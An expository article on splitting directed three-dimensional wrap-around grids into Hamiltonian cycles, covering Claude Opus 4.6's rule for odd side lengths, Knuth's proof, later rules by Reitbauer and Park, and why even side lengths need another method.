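# Splitting directed grids into Hamiltonian cycles: what remained open after Claude Opus 4.6 solved Knuth's problem, and what has been settled since

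## The problem, Claude's rule for odd m, and the cases it left open

A Hamilton decomposition of a network of one-way links divides all its links into closed routes that each visit every point exactly once. In late February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, found a rule that produces such a decomposition for every three-dimensional wrap-around grid with the same odd number of points along each side. Donald Knuth proved in *Claude's Cycles* (2026) that the rule works. Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford, had come upon the problem while writing about Hamiltonian cycles for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming* and spent several weeks on it. The first version of his note left open the case of grids with an even number of points per side, and it did not deal with grids that have four or more dimensions, unequal sides, or links that make other steps. People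 and AI systems took up these cases during 2026.

### The grid and its cycles

A directed graph, or digraph, consists of vertices joined by one-way arcs. The digraph in Knuth's problem is a cube-shaped grid that wraps around at its faces. In the smallest case in the problem, each side has three points, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 vertices. Each vertex is a triple of numbers i, j, k, each of them 0, 1 or 2. Knuth writes these triples without commas, as 000, 001, and so on up to 222.

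Three arcs leave every vertex. One raises i by 1, one raises j and one raises k. The addition is modulo 3, so 2 + 1 gives 0. For example, arcs lead from 012 to 112, 022 and 010. Three arcs also arrive at every vertex; those that arrive at 012 come from 212, 002 and 011. The grid has 81 arcs in total.

For side length m, the coordinates run from 0 to m − 1, the arithmetic is modulo m, and the grid has m³ vertices and 3m³ arcs. Mathematicians call it a directed torus. Park (2026), in *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori*, writes D_d(m) for the d-dimensional version, so Knuth's grid is D_3(m).

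A Hamiltonian cycle is a directed cycle that visits every vertex exactly once, so it has 27 arcs in the 27-vertex grid and m³ arcs in D_3(m). Each vertex has three outgoing arcs, and a Hamiltonian cycle uses one of them, so splitting all the arcs into Hamiltonian cycles takes exactly three cycles. Knuth's problem was to find "a general decomposition of the arcs into three directed m³-cycles" for every m above 2. "General" here means that one rule must cover all side lengths, rather than a separate list of arcs for each m.

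We can treat the three cycles as colours, labelled 0, 1 and 2. Each vertex has three outgoing arcs, which raise i, j and k respectively, and each must get a different colour. There are six ways to do this at a single vertex, so there are 6²⁷, or about 10²¹, ways for the whole 27-vertex grid. Most of them fail because two arcs of the same colour arrive at the same vertex. If every vertex has one outgoing and one incoming arc of each colour, then each colour forms closed cycles, but usually several short ones. The most obvious colouring gives colour 0 all the arcs that raise i, colour 1 those that raise j and colour 2 those that raise k. Colour 0 then runs from 000 to 100 to 200 and back to 000, and it forms nine such triangles to cover the 27 vertices.

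Hamiltonian cycles are plentiful. Knuth counted 11,502 of them in the 27-vertex grid. The difficulty is finding three that share no arc, using a pattern that also works for larger grids.

### What mathematicians knew before February 2026

In two dimensions the problem has an easy answer. The first cycle raises a vertex's first coordinate if the two coordinates sum to 0 modulo m, and otherwise raises the second. The second cycle does the opposite. For m = 3 the first cycle is 00, 10, 11, 12, 22, 20, 21, 01, 02 and back to 00, and the same rule works for every m from 2 upwards.

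The problem was harder in three dimensions. *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus* (Park, 2026) sets out the earlier results. For wrap-around grids whose arcs have no direction, Kotzig found decompositions into Hamiltonian cycles in two dimensions, and Foregger extended the result to several dimensions. For directed two-dimensional grids, Trotter and Erdős determined which have a Hamiltonian cycle, and Keating determined which split into two. Curran and Witte proved that a directed Hamiltonian cycle always exists in three or more dimensions if every side length is at least 2. But one cycle uses only a third of the arcs of D_3(m), and the theorem establishes nothing about the rest. Darijani, Miraftab and Witte Morris looked for Hamiltonian paths that share no arc, a weaker requirement because a path need not return to its start, but they could not settle some three-dimensional cases.

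Aubert and Schneider proved in 1982 that D_3(2), the eight-vertex grid with side length 2, has no Hamilton decomposition, which is why Knuth asked only about m above 2.

Knuth solved m = 3 himself and asked for a generalization in the answer to an exercise in the draft of the book. His friend Filip Stappers then found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, the largest grid having 4,096 vertices and 12,288 arcs. Knuth took the results as strong evidence that decompositions exist for all m above 2. But they did not provide a general construction, because a search finds a colouring for one grid at a time, and the colourings for m = 15 and m = 16 may share no visible pattern.

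### Claude's rule

Stappers gave the problem to Claude in Knuth's words. About an hour into the session, Claude wrote a short program that produced valid decompositions for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

The rule depends mainly on the sum of the three coordinates, s = (i + j + k) mod m. The vertices with a given value of s form a layer, so there are m layers of m² vertices each. Every arc raises one coordinate by 1, modulo m, and therefore leads from layer s to layer s + 1, also modulo m. Each of the three cycles thus passes through the layers in the same order and returns to its starting layer every m steps. Claude's rule treats the layers s = 0 and s = m − 1 specially and all the others alike. Within a layer, it applies a single test to i or j.

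| Layer | Condition | Colour 0 raises | Colour 1 raises | Colour 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | j is anything else | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1 | i is anything else | j | k | i |
| all other s | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| all other s | i is anything else | j | i | k |

This is the complete rule for every odd m. Each row contains i, j and k once each, so the three arcs from each vertex get different colours, but this alone does not guarantee that each colour forms a single Hamiltonian cycle.

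As an example of how the table works, colour 0 can be traced through the 27-vertex grid from 022. The coordinates add up to 4, which is 1 modulo 3, so the vertex lies in the ordinary layer. Since i is not 2, the last row applies and colour 0 raises j, which wraps from 2 to 0. At the next vertex, 002, s = 2, which is m − 1, and i = 0, so colour 0 raises k, which also wraps, and the route reaches 000. Now s = 0 and j is not 2, so k goes up again, to 001. The route continues through 011, 012, 010, 020 and 021, and has then visited all nine vertices with i = 0. At 021, s = 0 and j = 2, which is the only case where colour 0 raises i, so the route moves to 121. It goes through the nine vertices with i = 1, then the nine with i = 2, and returns to 022 after 27 steps.

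The other two colours move quite differently, and neither keeps the same value of i for long. From 000, colour 0 goes to 001. Colour 1 goes from 000 to 010, 110 and then 111, while colour 2 goes to 100, 101 and then 201.

Stappers ran Claude's program for every odd m from 3 to 101 and found three complete cycles each time. At m = 101, each cycle has more than a million vertices. Knuth then proved the result for all odd m.

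This rule works only when m is odd. For m = 4, the table gives colour 0 a route from 000 through 001, 011, 021, 022, 023, 033 and 003 and back to 000. That is eight steps, and a Hamiltonian cycle would need 64. As long as i = 0 and the route has not reached the vertex of layer 0 where colour 0 changes i, the third coordinate, k, goes up by 2 on every trip through the layers. Repeated steps of 2 reach every number modulo m when m is odd, but only half of them when m is even. For m = 4, the vertex where colour 0 changes i from 0 has an odd k, so a route that starts at 000 never reaches it.

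That calculation shows that the rule fails for even m, but it does not settle whether other decompositions exist. Stappers had already found decompositions for even side lengths up to 16. Claude reported finding some for 4, 6 and 8 during the same session, but no pattern that would extend to larger ones.

### The versions of Knuth's note

Knuth dated the note 28 February 2026 and has revised it several times since, so readers of different copies can get opposite impressions of whether the case of even m is solved. In the 2 March revision, that case is open and there are no postscripts. The C program in that revision will not compile because it lacks two closing parentheses, but its rule is the same as the one in the table above.

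In the revision of 6 March, Knuth added several postscripts and, at the very end, "breaking news" that the even case was settled. Ho Boon Suan in Singapore had used OpenAI's models to generate both a program for even m from 8 upwards and a proof that it works. Keston Aquino-Michaels had found a simpler construction with the help of GPT and Claude. Knuth left the main text as it was, so anyone who stops before the postscripts will still read that the problem "remains open for even values of m".

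On 16 March Knuth made smaller changes. One corrected the range of middle layers for the second cycle from 0 < s < m + 1, a misprint, to 0 < s < m − 1, which matters to anyone checking the rule against the appendix. The news about even m stayed at the end. Park's paper on equal-side tori cites a later revision, dated 14 April 2026.

*Claude's Cycles*, an entry in Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures stated in a form that a computer can check, still lists the case of even m above 2 as open. That was correct for the note's early text of 2 March but out of date by 6 March.

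Knuth wanted the result for a book that is still in progress. His draft of its section on Hamiltonian paths and cycles, *The Art of Computer Programming, Volume 4 Pre-Fascicle 8A* (Knuth, 2025), is dated 4 December 2025, almost three months before Claude's rule. In the preface, Knuth lists the exercises with a difficulty rating of 46 or more as research problems and asks readers whether they are still open. One exercise in the draft is related to the decomposition problem. In it, three Hamiltonian cycles must together cover all the edges of an undirected graph with 64 vertices.

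A newer draft was circulating by 10 April 2026. Li (2026) worked from it and settled one of its research problems, exercise 224, on Hamiltonian cycles in another family of digraphs. In *Recent News*, which also announces a lecture for 3 December, Knuth (2026) still describes the fascicle as "comparatively raw copy" and files *Claude's Cycles* under "unpublication", so the solution has no settled place yet in a finished volume. Faisal (2026) reported in *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* that Knuth retold the story of the problem at the lecture and described a flood of AI-assisted mail, some of it with unrequested answers to the research questions in his chapters.

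### What a reader could still ask in March 2026

Claude's rule and Knuth's proof disposed of D_3(m) for odd m. In March 2026 the following questions suggested themselves:

- For even m, is there a rule about as short as Claude's table, with a proof that a person can follow? Ho described the pattern in his first program as "way more complex" than the odd one, and that program started only at m = 8.
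- For odd m, is there a nicer solution? Claude's table treats i, j and k differently, and each of its three cycles needs a proof of its own. A better rule might have fewer cases, or treat the coordinates alike, or make the proof shorter.
- What happens in more than three dimensions? D_d(m) has m^d vertices with d outgoing arcs each, so the task is to find d Hamiltonian cycles that use every arc once. The smallest four-dimensional example with m = 3 already has 81 vertices and 324 arcs, and calls for four cycles.
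- What happens for m = 2 in other dimensions? Two dimensions cause no trouble, since the rule for the square grid works on four vertices, and three dimensions are impossible. Neither fact decides the case of four dimensions, or five.
- What if the sides are unequal, as in a grid of size 3 × 5 × 7? The coordinates then wrap around at different moments. In two dimensions this can be fatal: the 3 × 4 directed grid does not have even one Hamiltonian cycle.
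- What about other sets of steps? An arc might raise two coordinates at once, or raise one of them by 2, and there might be more kinds of arc than coordinates. For which sets of steps can one still divide all the arcs into Hamiltonian cycles?

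## How to check that a rule gives Hamiltonian cycles

For a single grid, a computer can start at 000, follow one colour and count the steps until the route is back at 000. The colour is a Hamiltonian cycle if the count is m³. But such checks, like Stappers's runs up to m = 101, always leave infinitely many side lengths untested. A proof for every m has to work from the rule itself, and the rule must pass three tests:

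1. At every vertex, the three colours raise three different coordinates.
2. Each colour is a permutation of the vertices, which means that exactly one arc of that colour arrives at every vertex.
3. For each colour, the return map on layer 0 is a single cycle of length m².

A rule passes the first test if each row of its table contains i, j and k once, as in Claude's table, but it can still fail the second. Suppose that in the 27-vertex grid colour 0 raises i at 000 and j at 120. Both arcs lead to 100. Colour 0 has only 27 arcs for 27 vertices, so no arc of colour 0 leads to some other vertex, and no closed route of colour 0 can pass through that vertex.

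The third test uses the fact that every route from layer 0 returns there after m steps. The return map F of a colour sends each vertex of layer 0 to the vertex that its route in that colour reaches after those m steps. Within layer s, i and j determine k, because the three coordinates add up to s modulo m. We can therefore picture a layer as an m × m square of pairs (i, j). An arc that raises i or j moves the pair one place in the square, and an arc that raises k changes the layer but not the pair. Knuth reports that Claude found this description in its fifteenth exploration and called the layers "fibers".

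### Why the return map is enough

Suppose a colour is a permutation, so it consists of closed cycles. Each cycle meets layer 0 once every m steps. If it meets layer 0 at a vertex v, it next meets it at F(v), then at F(F(v)), and so on. Suppose the cycle first comes back to v on its L-th return to layer 0. The cycle then has mL vertices, since it can be at v only when it is in layer 0.

Each cycle of L vertices in the return map thus corresponds to a cycle of mL vertices in the colour, and every cycle of the colour arises this way because it meets layer 0. If the return map is a single cycle, then L = m² and the colour's cycle has m³ vertices, which is the whole grid. Conversely, if the colour is a Hamiltonian cycle, it has only one cycle, so the return map also has only one, which contains all m² vertices of layer 0. A colour therefore passes the third test exactly when it is a Hamiltonian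 cycle.

We can use the same argument to count the cycles when a colouring fails. In the obvious colouring, colour 0 always raises i, so after m steps i returns to its starting value and the return map fixes every vertex of layer 0. The return map therefore has m² cycles of length 1, which correspond to m² cycles of length m in the grid. For m = 3 these are the nine triangles described earlier.

If the third test succeeds, the second does too, as Park proves in the paper on the directed 3-torus. Once two routes of one colour arrive at the same vertex, they stay together. If the return map is a single cycle, no two routes from layer 0 end at the same vertex, so the first step cannot have merged any of them. Since every layer has m² vertices, the first step therefore reaches every vertex of layer 1 exactly once. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

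Nothing so far requires m to be odd. *A proof for the even closed-form rule in Claude’s Cycles* (2026), which GPT-5.4 Pro wrote for Ho's program, starts with the same reduction to layer 0.

### The odometer

The reduction leaves a map on m² pairs, and we need a way to tell whether it is a single cycle. The standard example is the odometer, named after the mileage counter in a car. It sends a pair (u, v) to (u + 1, v + 1) if u = 0, and to (u + 1, v) otherwise, with all arithmetic modulo m. The first wheel turns at every step, and the second moves once for each full turn of the first. For m = 3 the pairs come in this order:

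00, 11, 21, 01, 12, 22, 02, 10, 20, and back to 00.

All nine pairs occur. The same is true for every m. In any m consecutive steps, u takes each value once, including 0, so v goes up exactly once and (u, v) becomes (u, v + 1). The coordinate u returns to its starting value only after a multiple of m steps, say km, and by then v has gone up by k. Both coordinates are back at their starting values only when k is a multiple of m, so the cycle has m² steps and contains all m² pairs.

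The return maps of actual rules are often a little less regular. The fast coordinate may move by 2 instead of 1, and the slow one may move several times during a turn. Park's paper on the 3-torus gives a criterion that covers these cases. It applies when each return changes j by a fixed step d and changes i by an amount that depends only on j. If Δ is the sum of the changes in i over all m values of j, the return map is a single cycle exactly when neither d nor Δ shares a factor greater than 1 with m.

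A number with no common factor with m is called a unit modulo m. Repeatedly adding a unit passes through all the residues, as steps of 2 do when m is odd. This explains both conditions. If d is a unit, m returns take j through each of its m values once and bring (i, j) to (i + Δ, j). If Δ is also a unit, i first gets back to its starting value after m such rounds of m returns, or m² returns in all. If d is not a unit, j misses some values. If d is a unit but Δ is not, i gets back sooner and the return map has several cycles.

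The criterion makes proofs short because it depends only on the total change in i, regardless of the values of j at which the changes happen or whether they come singly or together. Park's *Short Second Proof of the Odd-Modulus Directed Torus Hamilton Decomposition Theorem* (2026) extends the criterion by replacing the values of j with any finite set and the step d with any permutation that runs through this set in one cycle. A Hamiltonian cycle of a small grid can then serve as the fast wheel in a grid with one more dimension.

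### Reitbauer's rule, worked in full

The simplest known rule for odd m comes from Maximilian Reitbauer, whose note is entitled *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*. Knuth considers it "probably the simplest possible, from the standpoint of computation". Here is the whole rule:

| Layer | Condition | Colour 0 raises | Colour 1 raises | Colour 2 raises |
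|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | j = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| s = 0 | j is anything else | i | k | j |
| s = m − 1 | j = 0 | j | i | k |
| s = m − 1 | j is anything else | j | k | i |
| all other s | none | i | j | k |

Claude's rule tests i in some layers and j in others, while Reitbauer's tests only j and uses the obvious colouring in all but two layers. Each row of the table contains i, j and k once, so the rule passes the first test. We now follow each colour for one return, starting in layer 0 at a pair (i, j).

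**Colour 0** raises i in layer 0, unless j = m − 1, when it raises k. It then raises i in each of the m − 2 middle layers and j in layer m − 1. So j goes up by 1 per return. Normally i goes up m − 1 times, a change of −1 modulo m. If the return starts with j = m − 1, i goes up only m − 2 times, a change of −2. Over m returns, j takes each of its m values once, so i changes by −1 on m − 1 returns and by −2 on one. The total is −(m − 1) − 2 = −m − 1, which is −1 modulo m.

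**Colour 2** always raises j in layer 0 and k in the middle layers. In layer m − 1 it raises i, unless j is 0, in which case it raises k. Since j has already gone up by 1, it is 0 there only if the return started with j = m − 1. So j goes up by 1 per return, and i goes up by 1 on all but one return in each round, for a total of m − 1, or −1 modulo m.

**Colour 1.** In layer 0 this colour raises i if j = m − 1 and otherwise raises k. It raises j in each of the m − 2 middle layers, so each return changes j by −2 modulo m. In layer m − 1 it raises i if j is now 0, which means the return started with j = 2, and otherwise raises k. A return therefore raises i by 1 if it starts with j = m − 1 or j = 2. For m = 3 these are the same value of j, and a return starting there raises i by 2. In either case, the total increase in i over all starting values of j is 2.

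| Colour | Change in j per return | Change in i per return | Total change in i over all values of j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1, but −2 if j = m − 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −2 | 0, but +1 if j = m − 1 and +1 if j = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | +1 | +1, but 0 if j = m − 1 | −1 |

The numbers 1 and −1 are units for every m, so colours 0 and 2 are Hamiltonian cycles for every m above 2. Colour 1 has a step of −2 and a total of 2, which are units only when m is odd. The step must be a unit for j to take all its values, and the total must be a unit for i to do so. For odd m, all three return maps are therefore single cycles, and the rule gives a Hamilton decomposition.

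Reitbauer's note reaches this result in nearly the same way. For colours 0 and 2, it changes coordinates so that the odometer appears directly. Under colour 0, i + j stays the same from one return to the next, except that it falls by 1 when j wraps around from m − 1 to 0. Under colour 2, i − j behaves the same way. The lemma on return maps assumes that each colour is a permutation, which the note never checks. Park's argument about merging routes fills this small gap, because the three return maps are single cycles.

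### The check for m = 5

The grid with m = 5 has 125 vertices, 25 of them in layer 0. One of these is 122, since 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Here j = 2, so colour 1 raises k and leads to 123. In the three middle layers it raises j, going through 133 and 143 to 103. Now s = 4 and j = 0, so it raises i and returns to layer 0 at 203. The pair (i, j) has gone from (1, 2) to (2, 0), a change of +1 in i and −2 in j, as in the table.

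The following lines show one full round of j for each colour, beginning at i = 0, j = 0.

| Colour | Pairs (i, j) at successive visits to layer 0 | Change in i after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0), (4,1), (3,2), (2,3), (1,4), (4,0) | −1 |
| 1 | (0,0), (0,3), (0,1), (0,4), (1,2), (2,0) | 2 |
| 2 | (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4), (4,0) | −1 |

Each round takes five returns and ends at j = 0 with a new value of i. Under colours 0 and 2, the values of i at the start of each round are 0, 4, 3, 2, 1, in that order, and under colour 1 they are 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. All five values occur before 0 repeats, so each colour's cycle has 5 × 5 = 25 returns of five steps each, which gives the required 125 steps.

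### Knuth's proof for Claude's rule

Knuth proved Claude's rule by following its cycles directly. For colour 0, i changes only in layer 0 and only when j = m − 1, so the cycle splits into blocks, one for each value of i. The rest of the proof shows that every block contains all m vertices of layer 0 with that value of i, and that the last block leads back to the first.

- **The block i = 0.** The route enters at (0, m − 1, 2), in layer 1. On each trip through the layers, it raises k twice and j m − 2 times. In layer 0 the values of k are therefore 3, 5, 7 and so on, modulo m. The block ends when j = m − 1, which in layer 0 means k = 1. Because m is odd, these steps of 2 pass through all the other values of k before they reach 1.
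- **The blocks from i = 1 to i = m − 2.** The route raises k once per trip and j m − 1 times, so j falls by 1 from one visit to layer 0 to the next. It goes from m − 2 down to 0 and then to m − 1, where the block ends. This works whether m is odd or even.
- **The block i = m − 1.** The route now raises j once per trip and k in the other layers. In layer 0, j goes from 0 up to m − 1, again for any m. The next step leads to (0, m − 1, 2), where the first block began.

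For m = 5, the values of j in layer 0 are 2, 0, 3, 1, 4 in the block i = 0, then 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 in each of the next three blocks, and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 in the last. The change in j from one return to the next depends on i, whereas under Reitbauer's rule it is always the same. The criterion with a fixed step for j therefore does not apply to this cycle.

For colour 0, the proof uses odd m only in the block i = 0. Knuth's appendix gives the order of the layer-0 vertices for the other two colours, and both orders also depend on steps of 2. Under colour 1, i changes by −2 on every return to layer 0. Under colour 2, the cycle visits all the layer-0 vertices with a given j before moving to j − 2. So all three of Claude's cycles need m to be odd, while under Reitbauer's rule only the colour 1 cycle needs this.

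## Other solutions for odd m

Claude's rule and Reitbauer's belong to a family of exactly 760 rules that work for every odd m. Knuth found this number by studying only the 27-vertex grid, using a way to enlarge a cycle for m = 3 to any odd side length.

### Enlarging a cycle from m = 3

When m = 3, each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. For larger m, Knuth keeps 0 as 0, turns m − 1 into 2, and turns every value in between into 1. He does this to i, j and the layer number s, but not to k. The small grid's k is instead chosen so that its three coordinates add up to the converted s modulo 3. Each vertex of the large grid thus corresponds to one vertex of the small grid, and the step from it raises the same coordinate that the small cycle raises at that corresponding vertex.

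When m = 5, the vertex 301 has i = 3, which is between 0 and m − 1 and becomes 1; j = 0, which stays 0; and s = 4, which is m − 1 and becomes 2. The small k must then be 1, so 301 copies 101. In the small grid, Claude's colour 0 moves from 101 to 111 by raising j, so in the large grid it moves from 301 to 311. Converting k directly can give a different result. The vertex 334 has s = 0, and its i and j both become 1, so the small k is 1 and the vertex copies 111. If Knuth had converted its k = 4 directly, it would have become 2.

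Some vertices of the small grid have many copies. The vertex 112, for which i, j and s all lie strictly between 0 and m − 1, has (m − 2)³ copies. At m = 101, it determines the step at 970,299 of the 1,030,301 vertices.

Knuth calls a Hamiltonian cycle of the 27-vertex grid *generalizable* if this enlargement gives a Hamiltonian cycle for every odd m ≥ 3. Each of Claude's three cycles is generalizable, but most cycles are not. Knuth's example of one that fails is the first Hamiltonian cycle in dictionary order, which begins 000, 001, 002, 012, 010. At m = 5, its enlargement returns to 000 after 75 steps instead of 125.

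The problem is at the middle values of i. At m = 3, this cycle visits all nine vertices with i = 1, then leaves by a single arc from 110 to 210. At m = 5, three vertices with i = 1 (112, 121 and 130) copy vertex 110 of the small grid, and all three raise i. The arcs from the other 22 vertices with i = 1 lead to vertices that also have i = 1, and only one arc comes in from i = 0. These 23 arcs must serve 25 vertices, so at least two vertices have no incoming arc and no route can reach them. The route from 000 passes through all 25 vertices with i = 0, then only ten with i = 1, five with i = 2, ten with i = 3, and all 25 with i = 4.

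Claude's colour 0 avoids this, because it leaves each value of i by exactly one arc, however large m is.

### From single cycles to decompositions

A decomposition consists of three Hamiltonian cycles that together use every arc exactly once. Knuth calls a decomposition *Claude-like* if it comes from a rule that assigns the three coordinates to the three colours at each vertex based only on whether each of i, j and s is 0, m − 1 or neither. For m = 3, these conditions distinguish all 27 vertices, so every colouring of that grid defines a Claude-like rule, though usually one that doesn't produce a decomposition for larger m.

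Knuth proved that a Claude-like decomposition is valid for all odd m above 1 if and only if each of the three colours it defines for m = 3 is a generalizable cycle.

To prove this, suppose that all three colours are generalizable. For any odd m, each colour of the rule is the enlargement of the same colour at m = 3, so it is a Hamiltonian cycle. At every vertex the three colours raise different coordinates, because they raise the same coordinates as at a corresponding vertex of the m = 3 grid, where the three differ. Every arc therefore lies in exactly one of the three cycles. Conversely, if one colour is not generalizable, then for some odd m it is not a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rule fails for that m.

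The theorem reduces a question about infinitely many grids to a count in the smallest one. Of the 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles for m = 3, Knuth found that 1,012 enlarge to Hamiltonian cycles at m = 5. Sixteen of these fail at m = 7, which leaves 996. Knuth states that all 996 enlarge to Hamiltonian cycles for every odd m, although he proves this in his note only for the three cycles Claude found.

To count decompositions, Knuth set up an exact cover problem, in which one selects sets that together contain each item of a list exactly once. The items are the 81 arcs and the sets are the 11,502 Hamiltonian cycles, each with 27 arcs, so every solution consists of three cycles. There are 4,554 solutions. When he allowed only the 996 generalizable cycles, 760 solutions remained. By the theorem, these are exactly the Claude-like decompositions that are valid for all odd m.

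| Objects in the 27-vertex grid | Number |
|---|---|
| Hamiltonian cycles | 11,502 |
| Hamiltonian cycles that also work at m = 5 | 1,012 |
| Hamiltonian cycles that also work at m = 5 and m = 7, and then at all odd m | 996 |
| Hamilton decompositions | 4,554 |
| Hamilton decompositions made of three generalizable cycles | 760 |

Fewer than 9 percent of the cycles generalize, but one decomposition in six does. If the three cycles in a decomposition generalized independently at that rate, we would expect about three such decompositions, not 760, so generalizable cycles evidently tend to occur together. Some of the 760 are essentially the same. For instance, exchanging the roles of i and j in Claude's rule gives another rule on the list.

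Knuth searched several of the 760 solutions for one nicer than Claude's and found none. He missed number 369, the rule that Reitbauer sent him in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*.

The other 3,794 decompositions of the small grid do not extend to all odd m by this enlargement, but some might extend by another. The count of 760 also excludes rules that single out a value such as 1 or 3.

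### Rules that treat the coordinates alike

The grid stays the same if we rotate its coordinates, so that i replaces j, j replaces k, and k replaces i. The tidiest decomposition would have the same symmetry, because we would need to describe only one cycle and the rotation would produce the other two.

Claude came close to such a solution in its twenty-seventh exploration. It started with a cycle that raises i everywhere except in layer m − 1, where it raises k if i = 0 and j otherwise. Rotating the coordinates gave two more cycles, and all three were Hamiltonian for every m from 3 to 9. By Park's criterion, they are Hamiltonian for every m, even or odd, because the first cycle changes i by −1 on each return to layer 0, and the changes in j over all m values of i add up to −1.

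The three cycles use different arcs in every layer but the last. In the last layer they normally raise j, k and i respectively, which causes no conflict. But the first cycle departs from this pattern where i = 0, the second where j = 0 and the third where k = 0, and at each of these vertices two cycles use the same arc. These conflicts occur at 3(m − 1) vertices, or 24 out of 729 when m = 9. Claude could not remove them, and two explorations later, after ruling out many variants of the idea, it gave up the rotation.

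Knuth's list rules out any Claude-like decomposition that is valid for all odd m and unchanged by rotation. Rotating a decomposition of the 27-vertex grid always produces another decomposition, but the rotated cycles may not be generalizable, since the enlargement converts i and j but not k. To Knuth's surprise, 136 of the 760 remain generalizable after one rotation, but none does under both possible rotations. A decomposition unchanged by rotation would remain generalizable under both.

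These counts do not rule out a symmetric rule that is not Claude-like. For every even m from 4 upwards, Park constructs a symmetric decomposition in the paper on equal-side tori, in which a rotation of the coordinates carries each colour to the next.

### Rules by Aquino-Michaels and Park

Keston Aquino-Michaels and Sanghyun Park independently found other decompositions for odd m. Aquino-Michaels used a structured search with GPT and Claude, described in the 20-page paper *Completing Claude's cycles*. Knuth records the resulting decomposition as valid, but in his note he doesn't print the rule or identify it as one of the 760. Park instead started from the obvious colouring and changed it in small steps whose effects can be worked out exactly by hand.

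Each step exchanges two colours, an operation known as a Kempe swap. If we exchange colours 0 and 1 at a vertex v, the arc that had colour 0 now has colour 1, and at its far end it meets another arc of colour 1 from some vertex u. To avoid the clash, we must exchange the colours at u too, then perhaps at a further vertex, and so on until the chain closes at v. Exchanging the colours along the whole chain leaves every vertex with one incoming arc of each colour.

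In the obvious colouring, the chain for colours 0 and 1 goes from (i, j, k) to (i + 1, j − 1, k). It stays in one layer, keeps k fixed and closes after m vertices, so it forms a line. Exchanging two colours throughout a layer is also safe, because every chain lies within a single layer. Park's rule needs five exchanges:

1. colours 0 and 1 on the line k = 0 in layer 0;
2. colours 0 and 2 on the whole of layer 0;
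3. colours 0 and 1 on the whole of layer 0;
4. colours 0 and 1 on the line k = 0 in layer 1;
5. colours 0 and 2 on the whole of layer 1.

On the line in layer 0, colours 0, 1 and 2 start out raising i, j and k. After the first exchange they raise j, i and k, after the next k, i and j, and after the third i, k and j. The same bookkeeping for the other vertices gives the complete rule:

| Layer | Condition | Colour 0 raises | Colour 1 raises | Colour 2 raises |
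|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | k = 0 | i | k | j |
| s = 0 | k is anything else | j | k | i |
| s = 1 | k = 0 | k | i | j |
| s = 1 | k is anything else | k | j | i |
| all other s | none | i | j | k |

To find the return maps, we describe a vertex of layer 0 by the pair (i, k). Colour 0 raises i or j in layer 0, k in layer 1, and i in the remaining m − 2 layers. Colour 1 raises k in layer 0. In layer 1 it raises i if k is now 0 (that is, if the return started with k = m − 1) and j otherwise. It raises j in the remaining layers. Colour 2 raises j in both of the first two layers if k = 0 and i in both if not, since k does not change between the two tests. It raises k in the remaining layers.

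| Colour | Change in k per return | Change in i per return | Total change in i over all values of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −2, but −1 if k = 0 | 1 |
| 1 | +1 | 0, but +1 if k = m − 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −2 | +2, but 0 if k = 0 | −2 |

The numbers 1 and −2 are units modulo m for every odd m, so all three colours are Hamiltonian cycles. Park proves this by changing coordinates to turn each return map into the odometer. For colour 0, the coordinates u = k and v = i + 2k make one return exactly an odometer step. For colour 1, u = k + 1 and v = i do the same. Colour 2 requires dividing by −2, which is possible modulo m only when m is odd. At m = 5, dividing by −2 is the same as multiplying by 2, and the new coordinates are u = 2k and v = 2(i + k).

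Park's rule is closely related to Reitbauer's. If we rename Park's i, j and k as k, i and j, rename colours 0, 1 and 2 as 2, 0 and 1, and number the layers so that Park's layers 0 and 1 become m − 1 and 0, the two tables agree in every entry but one. In layer 0, the exceptional row applies where j = m − 1 in Reitbauer's table and where j = 0 in the renamed version of Park's. With this renaming, Park's rule is Claude-like, so it too is among the 760.

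Such a small difference doesn't matter, because Park's criterion depends only on the total change in i. The rule therefore still works for every odd m if we replace the two tests in Park's table with k = a in layer 0 and k = b in layer 1, for any fixed a and b. If a = 0, b = 3 and m is at least 5, no shift of the grid brings both test values into {0, m − 1}. Valid rules outside Knuth's class are thus easy to write down, even though the 760 are the only ones within it.

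For even m, colours 0 and 1 of Park's rule are still Hamiltonian cycles, but colour 2 splits into exactly m + 2 cycles. Each return to layer 0 changes k by −2, so the parity of k never changes. When k is odd, it is never 0, so i increases by 2 on each return and the route closes after m/2 returns, when i has increased by m. The m²/2 vertices of layer 0 with odd k therefore lie on m different cycles. When k is even, one return in each round of m/2 leaves i unchanged, so i changes by −2 per round and there are two cycles, one for each parity of i at k = 0. At m = 4 this gives six cycles instead of one. Further exchanges of two colours cannot repair the decomposition, because they preserve a sign that has the wrong value when m is even.

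## Why even m needs a different method

The three-dimensional grid with side length 2 has no Hamilton decomposition. Decompositions exist for every even m from 4 upwards, but no series of two-colour exchanges turns the obvious colouring into one. Such exchanges can produce all the rules of Claude, Reitbauer and Park for odd m, so a single argument shows that these rules fail for every even m.

### The grid with side length 2

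The vertices of D_3(2) are the eight corners of a cube. Adding 1 modulo 2 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so each of the cube's 12 edges carries two arcs, one in each direction. A Hamilton decomposition would split these 24 arcs into three cycles of eight arcs each.

Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved in a three-page article in 1982 that this is impossible. The claim can be verified by a finite check. Park notes that the grid has twelve Hamiltonian cycles, no three of which are arc-disjoint. The number twelve agrees with entry A066037 in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which gives six Hamiltonian cycles for the undirected cube, because each can be traversed in two directions.

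A Hamiltonian cycle of the cube must change each coordinate an even number of times to return to its start, and at least twice to reach every corner. Its eight steps therefore divide among the coordinates as 4 + 2 + 2.

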